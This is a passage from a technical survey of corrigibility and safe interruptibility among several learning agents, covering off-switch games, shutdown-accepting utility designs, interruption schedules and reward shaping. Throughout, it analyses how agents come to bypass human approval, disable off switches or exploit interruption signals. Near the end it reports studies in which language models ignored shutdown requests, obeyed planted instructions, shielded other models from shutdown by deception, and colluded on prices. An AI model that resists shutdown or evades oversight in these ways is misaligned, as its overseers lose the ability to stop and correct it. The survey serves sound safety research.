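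For example, let s = b = 1, and let both agents believe that u₁ and u₂ are independent with mean 0.3. Each waits when alone, because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5. Suppose that acting together adds 0.4, so f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ + 0.4. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's marginal contribution has a mean of 0.7, so agent 1 acts too. The same is true of agent 2, so both acting is an equilibrium. The table below shows the expected payoffs, which are the same for both agents.

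| Agent 1 | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Waits | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Switches off | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0 |

Acting is also better than waiting if the other agent waits (0.94 versus 0.92), so the only pure equilibrium is for both agents to act. If the bonus is 0.25 instead of 0.4, there is one equilibrium where both act and another where both wait. If the bonus is below 0.2, the only equilibrium is for both to wait.

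The agents in this example are not competing. Each expects the joint action to be worth 1 to the human and expects the human to block it by mistake too often. If they are right, the human gains on average from being bypassed, but an off switch is mainly for cases in which the agents are wrong.

Agents can also bypass the human because they disagree. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent believes that its own campaign has a mean value of 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with s = b = 1. Each would wait if the other were off. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. With both campaigns running, agent 1 expects −0.10 and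 agent 2 expects 0.10, although they would have expected 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited. Each launches because waiting would let the human run only the other's campaign.

The general result, the *non-compositionality theorem*, is that for some composition functions and beliefs, every agent is individually corrigible, yet everyone waiting is not the only equilibrium. The theorem only shows that such cases exist, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other functions, including the maximum and minimum of the two values. They call the additive case "knife-edge", which is right in the sense that individual and group corrigibility stop being equivalent as soon as additivity fails. Still, an agent well inside its threshold can tolerate some interaction. With m = 0.3, any constant bonus or penalty between −0.8 and 0.2 still leaves agent 1 waiting when agent 2 acts.

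### A perfectly rational human

Agrawal and colleagues also consider a benchmark in which the agents know the common payoffs and the human is perfectly rational. Waiting is then weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than acting or switching off, regardless of f or what the other agent does. This is because waiting leaves the human every option that either alternative would have left, and the human picks the best one.

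The comparison holds for each possible set of payoffs, so it also holds on average for agents that are unsure of the payoffs or disagree about them, as long as they are sure the human chooses perfectly. So in the common-payoff game, an individually corrigible agent bypasses the human only because it expects the human to make mistakes. The agents would wait under a wider range of beliefs if the human made better decisions or had a better interface for making them.

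The benchmark requires the human to know the payoffs, though, and the agents to have the same interests as the human they answer to. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025) drops the first assumption and finds that an agent with private information sometimes avoids shutdown, even when it is assisting a perfectly rational human.

### A crisis with two equilibria

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates what happens when interests conflict. Two nations each use an AI system to respond to cyber threats, and both systems detect a vulnerability in the world's submarine cables. Each system can act immediately, wait for its government, or switch itself off. The first number in each cell is system 1's payoff and the second is system 2's.

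| System 1 | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| Switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each system waits if the other is off, because 5 is more than 4. In one pure equilibrium both systems wait, and in the other both act. Acting is strictly better than waiting in the second, so the group fails the definition of corrigibility. Agrawal and colleagues present this as an illustration outside their common-payoff model.

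Switching off is never a good reply here, so suppose the other system waits with probability q and otherwise acts. The expected payoff is 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q from waiting and 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q from acting, so waiting is a best response whenever q is at least 1/3.

One could object that the definition is too strict, because a single bad equilibrium is enough for a group to fail it. Each system gets twice as much when both wait as when both act, and waiting is worthwhile for each if there is just a one-in-three chance that the other will wait.

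Whether the systems end up waiting depends on how they learn. Suppose each estimates q, the probability that the other waits, from how often it has waited in past rounds, and then chooses its best response. If both start with an estimate of 0.4, both wait, and their estimates rise towards 1. If both start at 0.3, both act, and their estimates fall towards 0. The payoffs and each system's willingness to wait when alone are the same in both cases.

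How quickly one system's fault affects the other also depends on how many past rounds the other considers. If both have waited for 100 rounds and one then starts acting because of a fault, the other's estimate of how often the faulty system waits, averaged over all rounds, stays at or above 1/3 for the next 200 rounds. If it considers only the last five rounds, four rounds of acting are enough to make it act as well.

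A system that anticipates its partner's learning could lead the pair back to waiting, but only if the game is repeated, not in a crisis that happens once. After 100 rounds in which both acted, it would have to wait for 50 rounds before its partner's estimate reached 1/3. It would lose 1 per round during that time and gain 3 per round afterwards, so it would recover its losses in another 17 rounds.

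The objection is right that the existence of a bad equilibrium does not show that the agents will reach it. A developer who trains both systems and controls how they start could reasonably accept this group. But someone who has to certify one system without knowing how the other learns can't rule out the bad equilibrium, so the strict definition is appropriate for them. In one respect, though, the definition is too weak, because it doesn't cover agents that never settle into an equilibrium. For some of the beliefs that Agrawal and colleagues plot with a split budget, no pure equilibrium exists, and the group is neither corrigible nor incorrigible by their definitions.

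Reporting the threshold for q would be more informative than reporting a pass or fail. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The threshold also shows what a repair must achieve. If a faster government response raised the payoff for waiting while the other acts from 2 to 2.5, the threshold would fall from 1/3 to 1/5. A bonus of more than 1 for waiting would make waiting best whatever the other system did.

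One developer could make this change alone. If system 1 always waits, system 2's best response is to wait too, because 6 is more than 4. But until system 2 learns this, system 1 gets 2 per round instead of 3, and this loss continues for as long as system 2 fails to adapt.

### Less rational humans and more deference

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) uses an even stricter definition, under which the only Nash equilibrium must be for both agents to ask the human. Each agent can take one of two ordinary actions or ask the human to choose between them. The human picks the better action with some probability and otherwise picks the worse one. The agents are unsure which of two games they are playing.

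When each agent has an action in both games that is best whatever the other agent does, the agents ask the human more often as the human becomes more rational. This fits the one-agent threshold, which rises as b falls. Dable-Heath and colleagues then replaced one of the games with a *harmonic game*, which, like rock-paper-scissors, has no pure equilibrium. For some beliefs, an agent asked more often as the human became less rational.

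A simpler game shows how this can happen. Agent 1 either asks the human or acts, and agent 2 goes left or right. The quality of the human's advice is r, a number between 0 and 1. Agent 1's payoff is listed first.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | r, 0 | 0, r |
| Acts | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In equilibrium, each agent randomises so that the other is indifferent between its two options. Agent 2 is indifferent when agent 1 asks with probability 1/(1 + r). If r falls from 1 to 0.5, this probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and agent 1's expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

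A designer who measures safety by how often agents ask could therefore conclude that the agents had become more deferential when oversight had in fact become worse. The result also describes equilibrium behaviour, which agents that learn by trial and error may never reach in these games.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also study a defender that can ask a human for help against an adversary, as in network security. If the human is perfectly rational and on the defender's side, the defender asks whenever it is unsure which of its actions is better. If the human chooses at random, the defender never strictly prefers to ask. These results hold whatever strategy the defender expects from the adversary. But the adversary in the model doesn't know that the human exists, so the model leaves out the possibility that a real attacker might learn when the defender pauses to ask, and strike then.

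### Learning wears away the reason to wait

Agrawal and colleagues treat beliefs as fixed when the agents choose, and leave open what happens when agents update them. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect, without having tested it, that agents that learn from human feedback will become sure of the human's preferences and, if the human sometimes errs, will stop asking.

Under the threshold formula, an agent can stop waiting just because it has become more certain of an action's value. Suppose it starts with s = 1 and each observation measures the value with an independent error of variance 1. After n observations, the variance of its estimate is 1/(n + 1), so with b = 1 its threshold is 1/(2(n + 1)). If the mean stays at 0.3, the agent stops waiting after one observation, because the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is below the mean.

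Other agents can speed up a robot's learning about the human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot learns about these preferences only from the human's decision about the switch. They warn that with other sources of information, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The human's decisions about other agents are one such source. If an agent sees the human judge the same proposal from nine other agents in one round, it learns as much as it would from nine rounds on its own.

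Dable-Heath and colleagues propose limiting how far agents can move from their initial beliefs. This would preserve deference, but the agents would adapt less well to the people they serve.

### Ranked utilities

The alternative is to make deference independent of uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025), also by Overman and Bayati, models oversight without assuming that the agent is unsure of the human's preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives the agent five separate utilities, in order of priority:

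1. deference, worth +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. low impact, using a version of attainable utility preservation
5. the ordinary task

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that a gain on the task can't make up for a failure of deference. For example, suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting instead of acting gains 20 on deference and loses at most 19 in total on the other terms: 12 on truth, 5 on impact and 2 on the task. Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, an optimal agent in a one-round game always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. This holds however irrational the human is and whatever the agent knows.

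The proof covers one assistant and one human. The assistant's deference score depends only on its own move, so another agent cannot make waiting less attractive by changing the task reward within its limits. But if another agent were about to disable the switch, and the assistant could prevent this only by acting without approval, waiting could lose it a further 8 on the second utility. The possible loss from waiting would then be 27, more than the gain of 20. Raising the first weight from 10 to 14 would give deference priority again.

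In a revised version, Nayebi measures changes to the switch against the stepwise inaction baseline. This removes the incentive to act, because the other agent's sabotage becomes part of the baseline. It also leaves the agent with no reason under this utility to protect the switch.

Nayebi also gives a theorem for repeated games, which allows for errors in learning the utilities. In the 2025 version, the safety margin for each of three properties must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest possible reward in one round. The margin for low impact is at most the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that satisfies it gives rewards in the next round less than a ninth of the weight of current rewards, and gives almost no weight to the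 effects of others adapting over many rounds.

The repeated version covers other agents that the assistant creates by requiring them to inherit the same five utilities, but independent agents don't inherit these utilities. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by an attacker, will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

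### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from any ordinary goal and constructs a version that does not give the agent a reason to resist being shut down or given a new goal. Hudson calls both of these *updates*. Each action now includes a choice to accept or reject updates, and rejecting them is free. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

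Q(s, a, reject) + δ if it accepts updates, and Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them

Here Q(s, a, reject) is the value of the action under the original goal if the agent rejects updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it maximizes only this immediate reward.

Suppose the best action is worth 10 if the agent rejects updates, and unplugging the off switch first reduces that value by 1. If accepting updates adds δ = 0.1, an agent that accepts them gets 10.1 if it leaves the switch alone and 9.1 if it unplugs it. An agent that rejects them gets 10 and 9. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone and accepts the update.

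Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until an update arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal. The performance result holds only if the environment doesn't respond to which goal the agent has, a condition that other learners can easily violate. Hudson expects violations to favour corrigible agents, because people will be more willing to cooperate with them. But a competitor might learn that the agent always accepts a shutdown request and look for ways to trigger one.

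Hudson's model is an MDP with one agent, so the proof covers other agents only if they follow fixed policies that depend on the present state. When other agents learn, the estimates of Q go out of date. The incentive to accept updates remains, because the rewards for accepting and rejecting include the same estimate and differ only in the bonus. The incentive to leave the switch alone is weaker. In the example, it depends on a difference of 1, so an error of more than 1 in the agent's estimates could reverse it.

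Another agent could also unplug the switch without the first agent giving up anything. Hudson notes that the transformation does not discourage an agent from preventing updates when it gives up nothing to do so, and recommends designing the update channel so that the agent would have to give up a lot to disrupt it. When other agents are present, the same must be true for them.

An extended version of the transformation also covers agents that the first agent creates, and any that those agents create. Each agent can reject updates on behalf of the agents below it, and a penalty discourages creating agents without the same property. Like Nayebi's framework, the extended version does not cover agents that someone else built.

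In one of Hudson's gridworld tests, an agent had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but leave an authorised one working. The transformed goal usually produced this behaviour, while the alternatives almost never did. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds a proof that transformed goals perform best among corrigible goals, and reports that language models given the goal in their prompts behaved corrigibly while writing code.

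## Interrupting agents that learn together

Safe interruptibility concerns agents that learn about interruptions only by trial and error, unlike the agent in the off-switch game, which knows about the switch and decides whether to wait for approval. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so the designer rewards it more. But half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though nobody meant to change its task.

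### One agent

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its environment. When a trigger occurs, such as a button press, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as standing still, with probability θ. Otherwise it carries on as usual. The designer must keep θ below 1 early in training and let it rise towards 1 over time, because an agent that always stood still in some state could never try its other actions there.

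An agent is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every interruption policy, some schedule of this kind meets the following condition: if the interruptions stopped at time t and the agent then followed what it had learned, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible reward from that point would shrink to zero as t grows.

With enough exploration, Q-learning passes because its update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there. Interruptions therefore affect which entries of the table the agent updates, but not the values those entries approach. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the Q-value of the action a′ that the agent really takes next:

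Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

If the operator forces the next action a′, SARSA uses the forced action's value to update its own value estimates. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is or 1 per step by moving to a second state. In the second state, the operator interrupts at least half the time, and the forced action earns nothing. Staying is worth 1.8, while moving is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 with them, so SARSA learns to stay. The remedy is to update using an a′ drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action.

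Researchers call Q-learning *off-policy*, because it can learn about the best policy while following another, and SARSA *on-policy*, because it learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that an on-policy algorithm can also ignore interruptions. The repaired SARSA is still on-policy, but it ignores them because of which next action it uses in its update. They trained four algorithms in a gridworld where the agent could disable its off switch. Q-learning and the repaired SARSA left the switch alone, while ordinary SARSA and an evolutionary search for high-reward policies disabled it.

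An agent that is indifferent to changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself. In a second gridworld, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) found a similar split with neural networks. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to disable the interruptions, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored them. Rainbow did so only because the researchers made it update on the action it had carried out rather than the one it had proposed.

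### Two cars

The definition compares the agent with an optimal policy, but an agent learning alongside others has no optimal policy until they stop changing their policies. It is also hard to say what the agent would have learned without interruptions. In the left-right game, agent 1's best choice without interruptions depends on what agent 2 would have learned without them, and there may be more than one answer.

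El Mhamdi and colleagues show what can go wrong with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for travelling fast and loses reward for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never touches the controls. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is close because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and if Adam later needs to slow down for snow, he can't do so safely.

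For example, suppose Bob's car earns a reward of 10 a minute at a safe distance if Adam doesn't brake and 4 if he does. It earns 8 a minute close behind Adam, where he never brakes. If Adam brakes in a fraction q of the minutes, keeping a safe distance earns 10 − 6q a minute on average. Bob's car does better by tailgating once q exceeds 1/3.

Using Q-learning in both cars would not prevent this. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so Orseau and Armstrong's theorem holds for it trivially. Bob's car correctly learns the best response to a car that sometimes brakes. Adam's fixed habit of braking is enough to cause the problem, even if Adam learns nothing. A malicious Adam could brake on purpose to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit.

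*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent safely, and for the agent to be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for this. Bob's car makes Adam afraid to use his brake without tampering with it, so a tamper-proof brake would not help.

### Dynamic safe interruptibility

El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the comparison with an optimal policy by two conditions on the learning process. They call the result *dynamic safe interruptibility*. For every trigger and interruption policy:

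1. *Exploration:* there is a schedule for θ, rising to 1, under which the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. *Independent updates:* given the current Q-values, the state and the action, the probabilities of the next Q-values do not depend on θ.

The new conditions don't require the agents to converge or perform well. Neither definition implies the other, which answers a question from a reviewer of the paper for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017). An agent that explores but never changes its Q-values satisfies both new conditions without learning the task. Conversely, a Q-learner whose updates depend on θ by a small amount that fades to zero still learns the optimal policy in an MDP but violates the condition on updates.

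A *neutral learning rule* is one whose formula does not use θ and whose recorded experiences do not depend on θ, given the state, all agents' actions and the Q-values. Q-learning and the repaired version of SARSA are neutral, but the original SARSA is not, because its experiences include the next action, which the operator may have forced.

The exploration condition is hardest to meet when the operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. Some combinations of actions then occur only if all m agents escape interruption and explore at the same step. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents meet the condition if each one explores with probability ε = c/log t at step t and obeys interruptions with probability θ = 1 − c′/log t, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1.

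They also propose the rates ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m), where n is the number of visits to the current state. These rates are too fast, because the probability that all m agents explore without interruption is (cc′)^m/n². This has a finite sum over all n, so the agents may try some combinations of actions only finitely often. Replacing the exponent 1/m with 1/(2m) changes the probability to (cc′)^m/n, which has an infinite sum. For a single agent, this gives the square-root rate that Orseau and Armstrong had proved sufficient.

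With the corrected rates and c = c′ = 1, θ reaches 0.9 after 100 visits to a state for one agent, 10,000 visits for two, and 10²⁰ visits for ten. Until then, each agent ignores more than a tenth of the attempts to interrupt it. With the logarithmic rates, θ reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps for any number of agents. But by then, ten agents all explore uninterrupted in the same step only about once in 10²⁰ steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice, since few operators would try to interrupt every agent all the time.

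### Agents that see every action

Joint-action learners, which keep a Q-value for each combination of everyone's actions, satisfy both conditions if they use a neutral learning rule and explore enough. The reward and the next state depend only on the current state and on what everyone did. An agent that knows those actions therefore makes the same update whether the agents chose them or an operator forced them.

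The theorem covers the Q-values but not how agents use them to choose actions. A joint-action learner that predicts others' moves from their past behaviour will count forced moves too. Bob's car could have accurate Q-values for every combination of actions and still tailgate, because it has seen Adam brake in half the minutes. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest extending the condition on updates to everything the policy depends on. They note that some neutral rules work in competitive games, but these require each agent to have access to the others' Q-values, which rival companies would be unlikely to share.

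### Agents that see only their own actions

Independent learners can fail even with a neutral learning rule. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if their choices match. An interruption forces agent 1 to play 0 and agent 2 to play 1. The operator tries to interrupt both agents in every round, and each obeys with probability θ, independently of the other.

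Suppose agent 2 currently prefers 1, and agent 1 plays 0. Agent 1 earns a reward only if agent 2 is not interrupted, explores, and picks 0. The probability of this is (1 − θ)ε/2, so agent 1's updates depend on θ, which violates the definition.

The practical damage is easier to see if agent 2 starts out preferring 0. The table gives agent 1's expected reward with ε = 0.1.

| θ | Agent 1 plays 0, agent 2 prefers 1 | Agent 1 plays 0, agent 2 prefers 0 | Agent 1 plays 1, agent 2 prefers 0 |
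|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.905 |

At θ = 0.9, agent 1 learns to play 1 because the operator keeps forcing agent 2 to play 1, and agent 2 learns to play 0 because the operator keeps forcing agent 1 to play 0. If the interruptions stop, the two match in only 9.5 per cent of rounds until they relearn, compared with 90.5 per cent for a pair that had settled on the same number without interruptions.

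This failure occurs even if agent 2 does not learn, as long as an operator sometimes overrides it. If a tester froze agent 2's preference for 0, agent 1 would still learn to play 1 while the interruptions continued.

### Discarding interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues' fix gives every agent a signal at each step that shows whether the operator interrupted anyone. Each agent then discards its experience from any step in which any agent was interrupted. In the remaining steps, all agents followed their own policies, so, given their current Q-values, rewards and next states occur as often as they would without interruptions. Independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration then satisfy dynamic safe interruptibility. For example, Bob's car would ignore the minutes in which Adam braked, compare 10 with 8, and keep its distance.

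Discarding data slows learning. If the operator tries to interrupt all m agents at every step, each agent keeps only a fraction (1 − θ)^m of its experience.

| θ | Share kept with 2 agents | Share kept with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.00000001% |

One of the NIPS reviewers called the method "overly strong" and asked whether agents could instead share a model of the interruptions.

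The signal also has to be very reliable. In the matching game with θ = 0.9 and agent 2 preferring 0, agent 2 acts freely in 10 per cent of rounds. If the signal misses a tenth of agent 2's interruptions, the operator forces its move in another 9 per cent of rounds without agent 1 finding out. Almost half of the data that agent 1 keeps is then misleading, and both of its actions appear to be worth 0.5. If the signal missed any more interruptions, agent 1 would learn the wrong action.

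A reliable signal may be hard to get when cars come from different companies. Another NIPS reviewer pointed out that cars of different brands might not exchange information about interruptions. A company could also benefit from sending false signals. If its cars reported an interruption whenever they cut in front of somebody, other cars would discard the evidence and never learn to expect this behavior.

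Even with an accurate signal, agents can learn biased values if they discard the wrong steps. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a one-agent example in which action b is worth γ/2 and action a is worth γ/3. Action a sometimes leads to a state where an interruption always occurs, and the designer deletes every episode that reaches that state. Only the episodes in which a turned out well remain, so its estimated value doubles to 2γ/3. The agent then prefers a, which makes interruptions more likely.

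El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this bias because they discard individual steps and the decision to interrupt depends on the situation before the agent acts. A safety system that overrides only certain proposed actions would not meet the second condition. If it blocked agent 2 whenever agent 2 was about to play 1, agent 2 would always play 0 in the remaining data, whatever it had learned to prefer.

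The repair also does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Interruptions still affect how often the agents visit each state and try each action, which can change the equilibrium they settle on. The same is true of joint-action learners. If the operator repeatedly makes both agents choose 0 in the matching game, they learn that choosing 0 together earns a reward of 1 before they have properly tried choosing 1 together, and they may settle on 0. Both outcomes are equally good in this game, but in a game where one equilibrium is safer, a designer who tested the agents without interruptions could not assume that they would reach the same equilibrium with interruptions.

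### Neural networks and language models

The proofs by El Mhamdi and colleagues assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, and they warn that it may overfit the states that interruptions keep pushing the agents into. They suggest training more often on experiences recorded long after the last interruption, but their paper reports no experiments. Nobody appears to have since published an extension or test of dynamic safe interruptibility with deep learning or language-model agents, although there is work on related problems.

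In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) added an adversary to the one-agent setting. They found a trade-off between how likely the agent is to end up following the optimal policy and how likely it is to escape a dangerous situation the adversary has created.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent experiment with deep learning, in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They trained a neural network with a memory of recent events to steer a simulated drone away from other aircraft, which did not learn. After a supervisor temporarily took control, the drone was more likely to collide because the forced manoeuvres had altered the network's memory. The best of three redesigned networks reduced collisions after interruptions by 74 per cent.

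This effect occurs after training, so discarding training data would not remove it. Language-model agents may have a similar weakness, since they can adapt to a partner within a single conversation. An agent that reads in its context that an operator keeps stopping another agent could change its behaviour without a parameter update. A designer would have to keep such messages out of the agent's context or check how it reacts to them.

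For language models, researchers have mostly tested whether an agent stops when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding work and gave seven models a way to verify who had sent them. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Without verification, Qwen 3.8 27B's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 unauthorised requests planted in the data it was reading. These tests involved one agent at a time and did not measure what agents learn from interruptions, but they suggest that the signal in El Mhamdi and colleagues' repair would also need authentication.

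*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) gives some evidence that current language models spontaneously tend to protect other models from shutdown, including by deception. If this tendency arises without training on interruptions, discarding interrupted steps will not remove it. *When Users Change Their Mind* and similar work on "interruptible" agents study a different problem, in which users revise a request midway.

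## Reward specification among adaptive agents and people

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from changing a task that the designer has already chosen. Reward specification comes earlier, when the designer writes the reward that defines the task. Other agents make specification harder because the same rewards can then lead to several outcomes, some bad for everyone. People make it harder still because the system may change what they want, and they may misreport what they want to steer the system.

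### One set of rewards, several outcomes

All optimal policies for a reward function in an MDP earn the same expected reward, so it matters little to the score which one the agent learns. In a Markov game, the reward functions lead to equilibria instead, which can differ greatly in value.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is bad for both players. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) uses the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments.

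| Agent 1 | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Agent 1 gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever agent 2 does, and the same is true for agent 2. Both therefore defect and get −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. This happens even though each reward function correctly describes what its agent's owner wants.

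Suppose the designer controls both agents and rewards each with the sum of the two payoffs. The sum is −2 if both cooperate, −3 if only one does and −4 if neither does. Cooperating now earns each agent one point more whatever the other does, so both cooperate.

If the game repeats, the original payoffs can support either cooperation or defection. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth −1/(1 − γ). Defecting brings 0 now and −2 in every later round, for a total of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if γ is at least 1/2, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium.

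Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports both cooperation and defection among AI agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers with identical costs each aimed to maximise their own profit, and undercutting the others corresponded to defecting. But agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The reward functions alone would have given little basis for predicting which game would end in cooperation.

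In the pricing game, sellers that maximise their combined profit will fix prices at their customers' expense, so the summed reward has to include everyone the outcome affects. Every agent also has to maximise this sum, because an agent that does so will cooperate even with a partner that always defects, and get −3 a round.

### A bonus that leaves the equilibria alone

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, and a badly chosen bonus can change the task. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in small circles near the start.

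In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following bonus whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the potential the agent gains on entering each state cancels the potential it loses on leaving, so the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. (If runs end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0.) Every policy's value changes by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A cyclist who circles back to the start gains nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus based on the agent's transitions will change the optimal policies in some MDP.

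Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the bonus changes the value of each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so the agent's best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. The cancellation holds for every possible sequence of states, so the guarantee, unlike the convergence theorem for Q-learning, holds even when the other agents are learning.

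But the bonus can change which equilibrium the agents learn. Suppose two robots each walk to either a heavy crate or a light one and then lift it. Lifting the heavy crate takes both robots and earns each of them 4, while a robot that tries to lift it alone earns 0. A robot that chooses the light crate always earns 3. It is an equilibrium for both robots to choose the heavy crate, and also for both to choose the light one.

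The robots use Q-learning with a step size of 0.5, no discounting and initial estimates of 0. Each first tries both crates twice, and by bad luck the other robot is always at the opposite crate. Each then picks the crate with the higher estimate.

| Bonus | Estimate for heavy after the trials | Estimate for light after the trials | Where both robots settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | Light crate, 3 each |
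| Potential of 5 at the heavy crate | 2.5 | 0.75 | Heavy crate, 4 each |

With the bonus, a robot gains 5 on reaching the heavy crate and loses 5 on lifting it. These cancel out, but Q-learning takes a few trips to propagate the loss back to the decision about where to walk. Meanwhile, both robots keep going to the heavy crate, where they now meet. Their estimate dips to 1.9 and then rises towards 4.

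If only one robot receives the bonus, it makes four more fruitless trips to the heavy crate and then switches to the light one. A bonus can also steer agents to a worse equilibrium, such as when the designer puts the potential at the light crate. After adding a potential-based bonus, designers have to test again unless they have already shown that every equilibrium is safe.

### Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

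A summed reward is hard to learn from in a large team. Suppose a robot shares one reward with 99 others, and each of the others adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1, so the total has a standard deviation of about 10. If the robot's choice of action changes the total by 1, then after 100 tries the average for that action is still uncertain by about 1, which is as large as the effect itself.

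*Difference rewards*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, remove most of this noise. If G is the team's total reward, z is what everyone did, and z₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent i did, then agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

where cᵢ is a default action for agent i. The second term does not depend on agent i's actual choice. Any change of action that raises Dᵢ therefore raises G by the same amount.

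In the prisoner's dilemma, let G be the summed payoff, and let each agent's reward be G minus the value G would have if that agent took the default action, which is to defect. Cooperating earns −2 − (−3) = 1 if the other agent cooperates, and −3 − (−4) = 1 if it defects. Defecting earns 0 in both cases, so both agents cooperate. The reward directly measures each agent's own effect on G.

Every joint choice that maximises G is a Nash equilibrium under difference rewards, but worse equilibria can remain. In the crate example, with staying at home as the default, each robot has a difference reward of 6 − 3 = 3 if both choose the light crate. A robot that switched to the heavy crate alone would get 3 − 3 = 0, so both stay with the light crate. The same difficulty arises with the three warehouse robots that jointly blocked a corridor, because each one's difference reward for the blockage is 0.

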